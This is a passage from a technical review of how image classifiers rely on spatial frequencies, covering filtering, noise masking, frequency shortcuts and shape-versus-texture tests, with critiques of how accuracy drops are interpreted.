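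The high-pass result is more striking, because the ordinary ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested kept only about 1% of its accuracy on high-pass pictures. Their filters were different, so we can't measure the gap exactly, but its direction matches Yedla and Dubey's results on smaller pictures. The experiment is also cleaner than the earlier one on CIFAR-10, which trained networks on one part of the spectrum but tested them on whole pictures.

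Yin and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with no frequencies above 22 cycles per image along either axis. It recognised 70.8% of test pictures, against 76.2% for a network with ordinary pictures. Removing the top four fifths of the frequency range along each axis therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the network was trained without those frequencies.

As defined, their high-pass filter keeps a square around the *highest* frequency, so a component survives only if its horizontal and vertical frequencies are both above the cutoff. The filter therefore removes exactly vertical and horizontal gratings, however fine they are. In one comparison the square is 223 components wide in a spectrum 224 wide. If the square is centred on the highest frequency, the filter removes only the mean and those gratings, which together make up 447 of the 50,176 components.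 In a picture with a $1/f$ spectrum, the gratings hold about a fifth of the contrast power. The network trained with this filter reached 75.0%, but that is weak evidence about high frequencies, since nearly all the low ones were still there.

### Maps of sensitivity to a single grating

Yin and colleagues added one grating at a time to the test pictures to find out which frequencies disturb a trained network. Each grating had a fixed strength and a random sign, and they added it independently to each colour channel. They plotted the error rate for each grating at its position in the spectrum and called the result a Fourier heat map.

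Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to gratings at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some gratings reduced accuracy to below 30%. Slightly stronger ones reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

Using gratings of the same strength at every frequency contributes to this pattern. On ImageNet the gratings changed pixel values by about 18 grey levels (root mean square), if the stated strength applies to each channel. For a photograph with a $1/f$ spectrum and a standard deviation of 0.2, the grating is about 1.4 times as strong as the photograph's own component at 1 cycle per image, and over 40 times as strong at 30 cycles. A network whose tolerance at each frequency was proportional to what photographs normally contain there would therefore still look most robust in the centre of the map.

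A heat map also shows which frequencies of noise mislead a network, and these need not be the frequencies it uses to get the right answer. On ImageNet, training with random pixel noise (Gaussian augmentation) raised accuracy on shot noise, the grain of pictures taken in dim light, from 43% to 68%, and made the network much less sensitive to high-frequency gratings. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only two percentage points. A network can therefore learn to recognise photographs almost as well while largely ignoring high-frequency noise, whatever the ordinary network used those frequencies for.

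### Trade-offs between augmentations

Making a classifier more robust to corruption in one part of the spectrum often makes it less robust to corruption in another. The table shows accuracy on undistorted CIFAR-10 pictures and under some of the 15 standard corruptions, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Training | Undistorted | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast | Mean of all 15 |
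|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise added | 94% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Low-pass pictures | 92% | 74% | 89% | 82% | 69% | 83% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, relative to the spectrum of a photograph, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues argue that noise training and adversarial training make a network depend on low frequencies, which helps with noise and blur but hurts with fog and reduced contrast. The network trained on low-pass pictures supports this argument, because it certainly depends on low frequencies and its scores follow the same pattern. Training with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of many picture alterations, largely avoids the trade-off. Yin and colleagues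 had removed its brightness and contrast changes, so the network was not trained directly on those corruptions.

Frequency does not fully explain how well a network copes with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the typical strength of fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% after ordinary training. The network did tolerate low-frequency gratings better, but random noise with the amplitudes of fog looks different from real fog, and tolerance of the noise did not carry over to fog. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because photographs have so much of their content at low frequencies.

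### Critical-band masking

Adding noise to one band is an old method from the study of hearing, which vision scientists later used to find the frequencies that people need for reading letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs and networks. The procedure has six steps:

1. Crop each photograph to 224 pixels, convert it to grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, so that strong noise does not push pixels out of range.
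2. Generate random noise and filter it to a band one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The seven bands have their centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.
3. Add the noise to the photograph with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Leave some photographs without noise.
4. Ask the observer to choose one of the 16 everyday classes, and work out the accuracy for each combination of band and strength.
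5. In each band, find the noise strength that brings accuracy down to 50%.
6. Fit a bell curve to these thresholds across the bands. The position of its peak is the centre of the critical band, and its width at half height is the bandwidth.

The noise has the same total power in every band, and a $1/f$ photograph has about the same power in every octave, so the comparison between bands is much fairer than with gratings of fixed strength. For a photograph whose standard deviation was 0.2 before the contrast reduction, even the weakest noise is slightly stronger than the photograph's own content in the same octave, and the strongest is about eleven times as strong, which masks that content almost completely.

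Fourteen people took the test online, each viewing 1,100 pictures for as long as they liked. Noise did the most harm between 28 and 56 cycles per image, and the fitted bandwidth was 1.00 octave, similar to earlier results for letters and gratings. The 76 networks, which included most of those in the model-vs-human benchmark, all had wider bands, from 2.30 octaves for the vision transformer ViT-B to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. The networks failed with noise at high and low frequencies that did not affect people.

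Masking is most informative when accuracy holds up, because an observer who still recognises pictures after noise has swamped an octave did not need that octave. People can do without most single octaves of the spectrum, but this does not show that they could do without several at once. A fall in accuracy is still ambiguous, though less so than in the earlier tests. The noise hides the picture's content in one band, but it also adds patterns of its own, and a network that has never learned to ignore such patterns may respond to them as if they belonged to an object.

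Filtering and masking can therefore give different results. Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained networks kept most of their accuracy when a filter removed the high frequencies, yet those in this experiment had the widest bands, and more adversarial training widened them further. A network can classify images well with a band removed but still make errors when that band is filled with noise. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods also give different results for people.

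### How the bandwidth depends on overall tolerance

The width of the fitted curve also depends on how the analysis codes the thresholds. Before fitting, Subramanian and colleagues gave a threshold of 0.02 a score of 4, 0.04 a score of 3, 0.08 a score of 2, 0.16 a score of 1, and anything higher a score of 0. In an invented example, a network might tolerate exactly a quarter as much noise as a person in every band.

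| Octaves from the most harmful band | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's threshold | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Person's score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's threshold | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Network's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The person and the network have the same preference for the middle band, but the person's curve is about 2 octaves wide at half height and the network's is about 4. Poor tolerance of noise in general can therefore look like a wide critical band. It is unclear how much of the published difference comes from this. Fitting the logarithm of the thresholds without a floor at 0.16 would help settle the question, although people would have to be tested with stronger noise.

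The human figure of 1.00 octaves is also not precise to two decimal places. The band centres are an octave apart, so a curve one octave wide can pass through at most two scores well above zero. The safest reading is that people use one or two of the seven bands under these conditions, and networks use considerably more.

Networks with a narrower band tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding the band's centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a narrower band might make networks more robust, but say that further experiments are needed to show whether the relationship is causal.

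### Ideal observers and newer models

A network's wide critical band could be a defect, or it could mean that the network uses information that people miss. To investigate this, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, added ideal observers to the comparison between people and networks. An ideal observer is a decision rule that makes the best possible use of the information in a task, so its critical band shows which frequencies carry that information. They tested five ideal observers and 18 networks on ImageNet's validation images, with all 1,000 classes.

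The networks' bands averaged about two octaves. Noise harmed the ideal observers most at the lowest frequencies, and its effect fell off as $1/f$, so they had no band in the middle of the spectrum. A narrow, human-like band is therefore not the best solution to the task, and even the networks' wider bands leave out informative frequencies.

In noise that covered the whole spectrum, the networks' efficiency was about 0.00007. Efficiency is usually defined as the contrast energy the ideal observer needs divided by the contrast energy the network needs. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so by that definition a network would need about 120 times as much contrast as the ideal observer. This may be a harsh standard, because ideal observers in such tasks often have a stored copy of every possible picture and only have to decide which one is under the noise. If the five ideal observers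 here worked that way, they solved an easier problem than a classifier that has to recognise dogs it has never seen.

In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) extended the masking test to more recent models and found that a considerable number outperformed people. They credit large datasets, training on pictures together with text, and scale, as well as the usual picture alterations. So the wide bands found in 2023 should not be read as a fixed weakness of neural networks. However, a model that is more accurate in noise has not necessarily adopted the human band. It may have become more tolerant of noise at every frequency, which alone would make its band look narrower under the scoring described above.

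### Retraining towards a chosen band

Retraining and band selection can be combined to test whether a preference for certain frequencies causes some other property of a network. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) started from networks trained both to classify pictures and to imitate recordings of human brain activity, which resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks. They estimated each network's reliance on a band from the share of the attack's power in that band, reasoning that an attack of limited size should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Across the networks, reliance on the human band (28 to 56 cycles per image) had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

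They then tried to produce the same robustness directly by scrambling the phases outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Networks trained to favour the human band came to rely on it more but became less robust, especially when 50% of the pictures were scrambled. Favouring the lowest frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, even though it shifted reliance far more than imitating the brain had done. The shift in frequency reliance was therefore not the cause of the original robustness, despite the correlation of 0.98.

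Shao and colleagues also did the reverse and scrambled only the human band. Robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled everything below 3.5 cycles per image. The networks could have compensated by relying more on the intact bands, so this kind of retraining cannot show how much the original network depended on the scrambled band. When Shao and colleagues compared methods, phase scrambling shifted the networks' reliance to the intended band more precisely than filtering did.

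### Removing one frequency at a time

The smallest possible filter removes a single frequency. In a 224-pixel picture with a $1/f$ spectrum, a pair of components at 8 cycles per image has about 0.1% of the contrast power. Without it the picture looks the same and is hardly less similar to the network's training images, so a change in the output is unlikely to come from the picture being unusual.

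In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used this idea to look for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough to make a network name a particular class. (A different group ran the CIFAR-10 experiments on high frequencies.) For each class in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from all the pictures and recorded how much the network's loss rose. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They ranked the frequencies by the rise in loss and kept the top 5%.

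The second stage tests those frequencies by themselves. Wang and colleagues filtered every test picture, from all ten classes, to keep only the top 5% of frequencies for one class. The true positive rate is the share of pictures of that class that the network still recognises. The false positive rate is the share of pictures from the other nine classes that it now assigns to that class. If only the true positive rate is high, the frequencies contain enough information to recognise the class. If both rates are high, the frequencies push the network towards that class whatever the picture shows, which Wang and colleagues call a shortcut.

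### Zebras, hummingbirds and container ships

Two classes in ImageNet-10 have unusual amplitude spectra. Zebra pictures have more power than most other classes at middle and high frequencies, as one would expect from stripes. Hummingbird pictures have less power than most across nearly the whole spectrum. A ResNet-18 learned both classes early. In the first 1,200 training steps, it generally had higher precision on zebras and higher recall on hummingbirds than on other classes.

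Only the zebra class showed a clear frequency shortcut. With 5% of the frequencies, the trained ResNet-18 still recognised 40 of the 50 zebra pictures, but it also labelled 53 of the 450 other pictures as zebras, compared with one before filtering. It recognised 20 of the 50 hummingbird pictures and labelled 9 of the 450 others as hummingbirds. A distinctive spectrum can therefore help a network learn a class early in training, even if no small set of frequencies triggers that answer later.

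The table gives the true and false positive rates for three classes after filtering, each with the frequencies that mattered most to the network in question.

| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
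| ResNet-18 with altered textures | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |
| VGG-16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% |

Training mostly changes which shortcuts a network has rather than removing them. Replacing the textures in the training pictures removed the zebra shortcut but created a much stronger one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape. AutoAugment came closest to removing all three shortcuts. Larger networks also had shortcuts, and a vision transformer responded to some of the frequencies that Wang and colleagues had selected for a ResNet-18.

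They also built artificial pictures in which one of four classes had frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first whichever band was used, even the highest. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 learn coarse structure before fine detail, but this result suggests that the order depends on which frequencies separate the classes best.

Calling this a "shortcut" implies that the network has missed something important, which the test alone does not show. Wang and colleagues do report one real mistake, in which the network confidently classified a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra. They also tested it on drawings, toys and other renditions of horses, counting "zebra" as the correct answer because the two animals have the same shape. The ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 2 of 70 pictures. But the presence or absence of stripes is a good basis for deciding whether an animal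 is a zebra.

A high false positive rate may also occur because the network has a default answer for pictures very unlike photographs, such as those with only 5% of their frequencies. ResNet-152, for example, classified phase-scrambled pictures as dogs or birds. Filtering with random sets of the same number of frequencies would reveal such a default. If the network still classifies the filtered pictures as "container ship", the selected frequencies are not special.

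### Frequencies that work together

Removing one frequency at a time can also miss frequencies that matter only as a group. Zebra stripes, for example, spread over many neighbouring components, so removing one may barely affect the network. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search for sets of frequencies. They divide the spectrum into large patches, keep a random 60% of them, and measure the loss for each class on pictures with only those frequencies. The best sets go on to the next stage, where the patches are smaller. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum is left ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$).

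The search made it practical to study all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, taking about 220 hours of computing instead of an estimated 8,500. Convolutional networks and transformers could both recognise some classes from a few frequencies. They recognised those classes well in new test sets that preserve texture, but poorly in sketches, cartoons and other renditions. The 2025 definition is looser than the earlier one because it requires only a high true positive rate. The search therefore finds sets of frequencies that are sufficient for recognising a class, but doesn't show that they would make a network assign pictures of other classes to it. The sets are also not unique. For aeroplanes, repeated searches found stripes in different directions.

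Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used an optimiser to choose which frequencies to keep. They froze a network trained on five ImageNet classes, gave every frequency an adjustable weight, and reduced the weights as far as possible without changing the network's loss. For a single picture, very few frequencies remained. People could not recognise the resulting image, although the network's performance stayed the same. When Karantzas and colleagues removed only those frequencies, people recognised the pictures easily, but the network's accuracy dropped by about 45%.

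A mask learned for a single picture may supply part of the answer itself, because the optimiser uses the correct label and can adjust tens of thousands of weights for that picture. Karantzas and colleagues found that a mask learned from the original picture also restored the correct answer after an adversarial attack on it. The mask may select robust features, or it may itself steer the network towards the correct class. Learning masks for deliberately wrong labels would distinguish between these explanations. If those masks worked equally well, we could infer little about the network's normal behaviour from the surviving frequencies.

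Researchers can also measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency without altering the picture. To a first approximation, removing a component changes the loss by the component's amplitude times the slope of the loss in that direction. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure this slope for all frequencies at once. They compute how the loss changes with each pixel and take the Fourier transform, which they prove gives the slope for each frequency component. Sensitivity varied with the dataset, training method and architecture, and ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. Because the pictures are unaltered, unfamiliarity cannot affect the result. However, slopes describe only tiny changes, and a steep slope at a frequency where photographs have almost no power may matter little in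 practice.

### Octave bands in images of tissue

Removing a whole octave is a compromise between removing single frequencies and applying the broad filters of the earlier tests. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) used it to find out why networks detected prostate tumours less well in infrared images than in colour images of the same tissue after staining. The infrared images have ten channels that record the tissue's chemistry, and should contain more information. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on them was 76.4% accurate, compared with 83.9% for one trained on the stained images.

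Oh and colleagues removed each of seven octaves in turn, with the same centres as in the masking experiment. They measured how far the network's probabilities moved using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Unlike an error count, this registers a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. For stained tissue, 51% of the total response came from above 56 cycles per image, where patterns repeat every 18 micrometres or less. For infrared images, over 70% came from below 3.5 cycles per image, where patterns are about 300 micrometres wide or more.

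Removing an octave still produces an unfamiliar image, particularly at low frequencies, where it can change the broad colours. If the lowest range included the zero-frequency term, removing that range also removed the mean of every channel. Oh and colleagues therefore checked the result by training new networks on images that they had shrunk and enlarged again. In the extreme case each image became a single uniform colour or, for infrared, a single ten-number spectrum. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on stained tissue but by less than half a point on infrared images, where the new network gave the same answer as the original for 84% of the images.

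Removing octaves tests the original network, but on unfamiliar images. Retraining avoids that problem by making the images familiar, but it produces a new network. Both tests produced the same result, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the infrared network's weak response to fine detail.

A further experiment shows that the infrared images contained usable structural detail. Oh and colleagues trained a separate network to convert infrared images into artificial stained ones, and a classifier trained on these reached 83.2%. The conversion cannot add information about the tissue that the infrared image lacks. Oh and colleagues conclude that the chemical signal was so easy to learn, and classified so many images correctly, that training did little to make the infrared network learn the tissue's structure as well.

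## From an accuracy drop to a claim about frequency reliance

Oh and colleagues could attribute their infrared network's answers to coarse patterns because two tests with different weaknesses agreed. Many studies have only one test. A classifier falls from 80% to 40% on low-pass pictures, for example, and the researcher concludes that it relies on high frequencies. But frequency reliance concerns how the classifier handles ordinary pictures, and the 40% comes from altered ones. To get from one to the other, the researcher has to assume three things:

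1. The manipulation removed the intended cue and changed nothing else that affects the answer.
2. The altered pictures are similar enough to the training pictures for the classifier to work as it normally does.
3. On intact pictures, the classifier uses the same cues as on altered ones.

Inferring frequency reliance from an accuracy drop requires assumptions that may not hold. A high-pass filter lowers contrast as well as removing coarse structure, and power equalisation adds cloudy noise. Retraining on altered pictures often restores much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop. A classifier can also change its strategy when its usual cue disappears. For example, one network's shape bias rose as Wolff and colleagues blurred the test pictures more heavily.

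High accuracy on altered pictures is easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy. If the classifier still recognises the pictures, the manipulation's side effects and the pictures' unfamiliarity cannot have done much harm, and the classifier evidently did not need what the manipulation removed. It may still use the removed part when it is present.

### Sufficient and necessary bands

A frequency band is sufficient for a picture if the classifier gets the picture right from that band alone, and necessary if the classifier gets it wrong without that band. When a filter splits the spectrum in two, low-pass accuracy measures how often the low band is sufficient. The high band was necessary for the pictures that the classifier no longer gets right after low-pass filtering. The table shows results for an invented classifier on 100 test pictures.

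| What the classifier needs | Pictures | Right after low-pass filter | Right after high-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either band | 60 | yes | yes |
| The low band | 15 | yes | no |
| The high band | 10 | no | yes |
| Both bands together | 5 | no | no |
| (wrong even on the original) | 10 | no | no |

This classifier scores 90% on originals, 75% on low-pass pictures and 70% on high-pass pictures, so it can classify most pictures from either band alone. Someone who ran only one of the tests might wrongly conclude that the classifier makes little use of the band that test removed. The drops of 15 and 20 points add up to 35, not 90, so a drop is not the share of the accuracy that a band supplies.

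Running both filters gives a rough measure of the overlap. Let $O$, $L$ and $H$ be the numbers of correct answers on original, low-pass and high-pass pictures. If filtering never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

$$L + H - O = E - B$$

where $E$ is the number of pictures for which either band is sufficient and $B$ the number that need both. Here the result is 55. A positive result is a lower bound on $E$, and a negative one, with its sign reversed, is a lower bound on $B$.

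Whether a band is sufficient also depends on whether accuracy is measured on training pictures or new ones. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a ResNet-18 trained on low or high frequencies from STL-10, a set of small photographs. The missing band came from another training picture, so every picture kept a full spectrum. The network reached high accuracy on the training pictures with either band, but it did poorly on new pictures when trained on high frequencies. It had probably memorised much of its training set, which is possible with any sufficiently detailed signal.

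A classifier can even be more accurate on a small set of frequencies than on the whole picture. In their search for frequency shortcuts across ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of intact pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures kept only about 5% of their spectrum. Restoring the other 95% therefore changed the answer for at least 28% of the pictures, so the network must use some of those frequencies too, even though they lower its accuracy. This counts against Wang and colleagues' interpretation that the network relies predominantly on the few frequencies they kept.

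### Answers that a filter repairs

Filtering turns some wrong answers into right ones, but overall accuracy doesn't show this. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The standard network misclassified 2,140 pictures that the adversarially trained one got right. With a sharp low-pass filter at 50 cycles per image applied to the pictures, the standard network got 31.8% of those 2,140 right. It also misclassified 14.9% of the 33,071 pictures that both networks had originally got right. In these two groups alone, the filter corrected about 680 answers and made about 4,900 wrong.

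Zhang and colleagues argue that high frequencies had misled the network on the repaired pictures. A simpler explanation is that the network was nearly undecided on many of these pictures, so almost any small change would correct some of them. This fits their finding that cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group of 2,140 and added roughly as many others. Adding random noise of the same strength as the removed frequencies would show how many repairs to expect from any disturbance.

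Zhang and colleagues also combined the frequencies above 50 cycles from the misclassified pictures with the low frequencies of pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the hybrid the misclassified picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs. They conclude that high frequencies cause errors only in combination with the coarse structure of their original picture. However, removing the high frequencies had failed to correct 68% of the misclassified pictures, so many of those errors may have had another cause. The low rate does show that one cannot assume a band will produce the same label when it is moved to another picture.

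### Five scores from an invented classifier

The next classifier is also invented. Its test set has 800 greyscale images, 50 from each of 16 classes. The low-pass filter is a Gaussian that halves the amplitude at 14 cycles per image. The high-pass filter subtracts the blurred copy from the original and leaves the contrast low.

| Score | Strongest justified sentence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
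| 80% on originals | The classifier recognises four in five intact grey pictures from these classes. | "It has learned what these objects look like." |
| 40% after low-pass filtering | What passes this filter is enough for the classifier to do far better than guessing. | "Half of its accuracy comes from high frequencies." |
| 5% after high-pass filtering | The classifier cannot recognise these faint high-pass pictures. | "It does not use high frequencies." |
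| 7% after full phase scrambling | There is no sign that the classifier can recognise pictures from their amplitude spectra alone. | "It recognises objects by their shape." |
| 70% after power equalisation | For most pictures, the classifier does not need the picture's own amplitudes. | "Amplitudes account for the other 10 points." |

Guessing would give 50 correct answers out of 800, with a standard deviation of about 7. The high-pass score corresponds to 40 correct answers and the phase-scrambled score to 56, so neither differs reliably from chance. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use a version of relative accuracy that makes this easy to see:

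$$R = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

The chance-corrected ratio $R$ is 0 at chance and 1 at the original accuracy. For the invented classifier, $R$ is 0.46 after low-pass filtering, −0.02 after high-pass filtering, 0.01 after phase scrambling and 0.86 after power equalisation. Without the correction, the ratios for the high-pass and phase-scrambled pictures would be 0.06 and 0.09, which could be mistaken for a small remaining ability to classify them.

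Accuracy halves under low-pass filtering, which suggests that the classifier relies on high frequencies, yet it cannot recognise anything from high frequencies alone. Both results are possible if the classifier needs the two bands together. In percentage points, $L + H - O$ is $40 + 5 - 80 = -35$, so at face value at least 35% of the pictures, or 280 of them, need both bands. Fine detail might help the classifier identify a coarse outline, even if it is of little use alone.

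The 35% can't be taken at face value, because it also includes every picture that the classifier stopped recognising for some other reason. The high-pass pictures are faint, so the first thing to try is restoring their contrast. If accuracy then rose to 30%, the original 5% would have been mostly due to low contrast. A network retrained on the low-pass pictures might reach 75%, which would show that they still contain nearly all the necessary information. The original classifier's 40% would then reflect what it had learned to do with blurred pictures more than what the filter had removed.

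The 10-point drop from power equalisation is similarly hard to interpret, because replacing the amplitudes adds noise. If the classifier also scored 70% when each picture was given the mean spectrum of its own class, the drop would not be evidence that it used amplitude differences between classes. The score on phase-scrambled pictures cannot settle this, because amplitudes could help the classifier choose between two likely answers even if it could not classify a picture from amplitudes alone.

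### Is high frequency texture and low frequency shape?

Texture and shape do not occupy separate frequency bands. A sharp outline has components at every frequency, and a coarse pattern such as broad stripes or roof tiles can lie entirely at low ones. Blurring a picture of a fork removes much of its shape as well as its texture. Researchers nevertheless often interpret results about frequencies as results about visual features, on the grounds that texture is fine and shape is coarse.

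Burgert and colleagues measured how several filters change 800 ImageNet pictures. They measured texture by the average variance within small windows and the share of power at high frequencies. For shape, they used edge similarity, which compares maps of edge strength before and after filtering, and gradient correlation, which compares the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. All four measures equal 1 for the original picture. The bilateral filter in the table averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.

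| Filter | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 2 pixels | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |

Gaussian blur cuts high-frequency energy to 0.31 of the original but also cuts gradient correlation to 0.58. An accuracy drop after blurring could therefore come from damaged shape as well as missing texture. The bilateral filter preserves gradients much better but removes less texture.

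The measures do not separate shape from texture cleanly. Burgert and colleagues count everything above 11 cycles per image as high-frequency, which in a 224-pixel picture means any component that repeats at least once every 20 pixels. Most outlines contain many such components. Gradient correlation has the opposite problem, because textures such as fur have gradients too. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers both shape measures, although the object's shape has not changed.

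Shape bias and low-frequency bias tend to occur together. Gavrikov and Keuper measured both in their 48 ResNet-50 networks, defining low-frequency bias as the ratio of accuracy on low-pass filtered images to accuracy on intact images. They found a rank correlation of 0.66.

| Network | Shape bias | Low-frequency bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pictures with altered textures | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Standard | 0.21 | 0.63 |

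These two networks are outliers from the trend, but they are enough to refute the idea that low frequency is equivalent to shape. The standard network keeps a larger share of its ordinary accuracy on low-pass pictures than the other network does, yet it mostly follows texture when texture and shape conflict. The other network mostly follows shape, and Gavrikov and Keuper note that it can also use some high-frequency cues. It was trained on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the class, so it could not rely on texture during training, but nothing forced it to ignore sharp outlines.

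### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues used their filters to test people and 12 networks. They chose 50 pictures for each of 16 classes, mostly those that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. To suppress shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They suppressed texture with the bilateral filter and colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. The table shows relative accuracy, not corrected for chance, for people and seven of the networks.

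| | Tiles, 3 by 3 | Tiles, 6 by 6 | Bilateral filter | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
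| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

Both people and networks lose the most accuracy when the tiles are small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. Modern training more than doubles the ResNet-50's score on small tiles without changing its architecture, so the weakness cannot be a fixed property of such networks.

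Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network's answer counted as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, while people had to choose the right name. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable class instead, ConvNeXtV2's score on small tiles rose from 0.65 to 0.75, almost the human level. The basic ResNet-50 rose only from 0.28 to 0.36, so most of its gap with people remained.

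As well as removing shape, shuffling into a 6 by 6 grid of tiles about 37 pixels wide rearranges everything coarser than about 6 cycles per image and adds sharp seams at every tile border. Shuffled pictures score exactly 1.000 on the texture measures, but the formula cuts off any increase, so an increase caused by the seams would not show. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks, and that modern training includes alterations, such as blanking out squares, that produce pictures similar to the shuffled ones.

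The easy test pictures may understate the role of texture. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, mean relative accuracy was 0.62 after bilateral filtering, which removes texture, and 0.24 after shuffling with the 6 by 6 grid. Removing texture therefore did more harm when networks had to tell similar classes apart, although 88% of the classes still lost more accuracy from shuffling. ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs were also much more sensitive to texture removal than those trained on everyday objects, which is unsurprising when the classes include farmland and residential areas.

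### Comparing drops at equal damage

The larger problem is that the strength of each manipulation is arbitrary. Shuffling 36 tiles might destroy more of what distinguishes the classes than a mild bilateral filter does. Any classifier would then lose more accuracy from shuffling, whatever features it relied on.

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the manipulations on a common scale. They describe each picture by the strength of its patterns at several scales in 21 regions, then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 classes. Let $J$ be the spread between class averages divided by the spread within classes. Their index of damage is

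$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0 if the classes are as separable as before. At equal values of this index, five convolutional networks all lost more accuracy from Gaussian blur than from a distortion that bends the picture like a rubber sheet. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' result.

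Matching the damage is a good idea, but the result may have reversed for another reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced tile shuffling with the smoother distortion, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. At their standard settings, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The choice of manipulation probably explains much of the disagreement.

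The index also has a statistical weakness. Jiang and colleagues fit the separating combinations to the same 800 pictures they use to compute $J_{\text{original}}$, with up to 512 numbers per picture. With that many numbers, a fit can partly separate the classes even if the numbers are random. Some of the apparent damage after a manipulation may therefore be the loss of accidental patterns in those 800 pictures. Fitting on one set of pictures and measuring on another would remove this problem.

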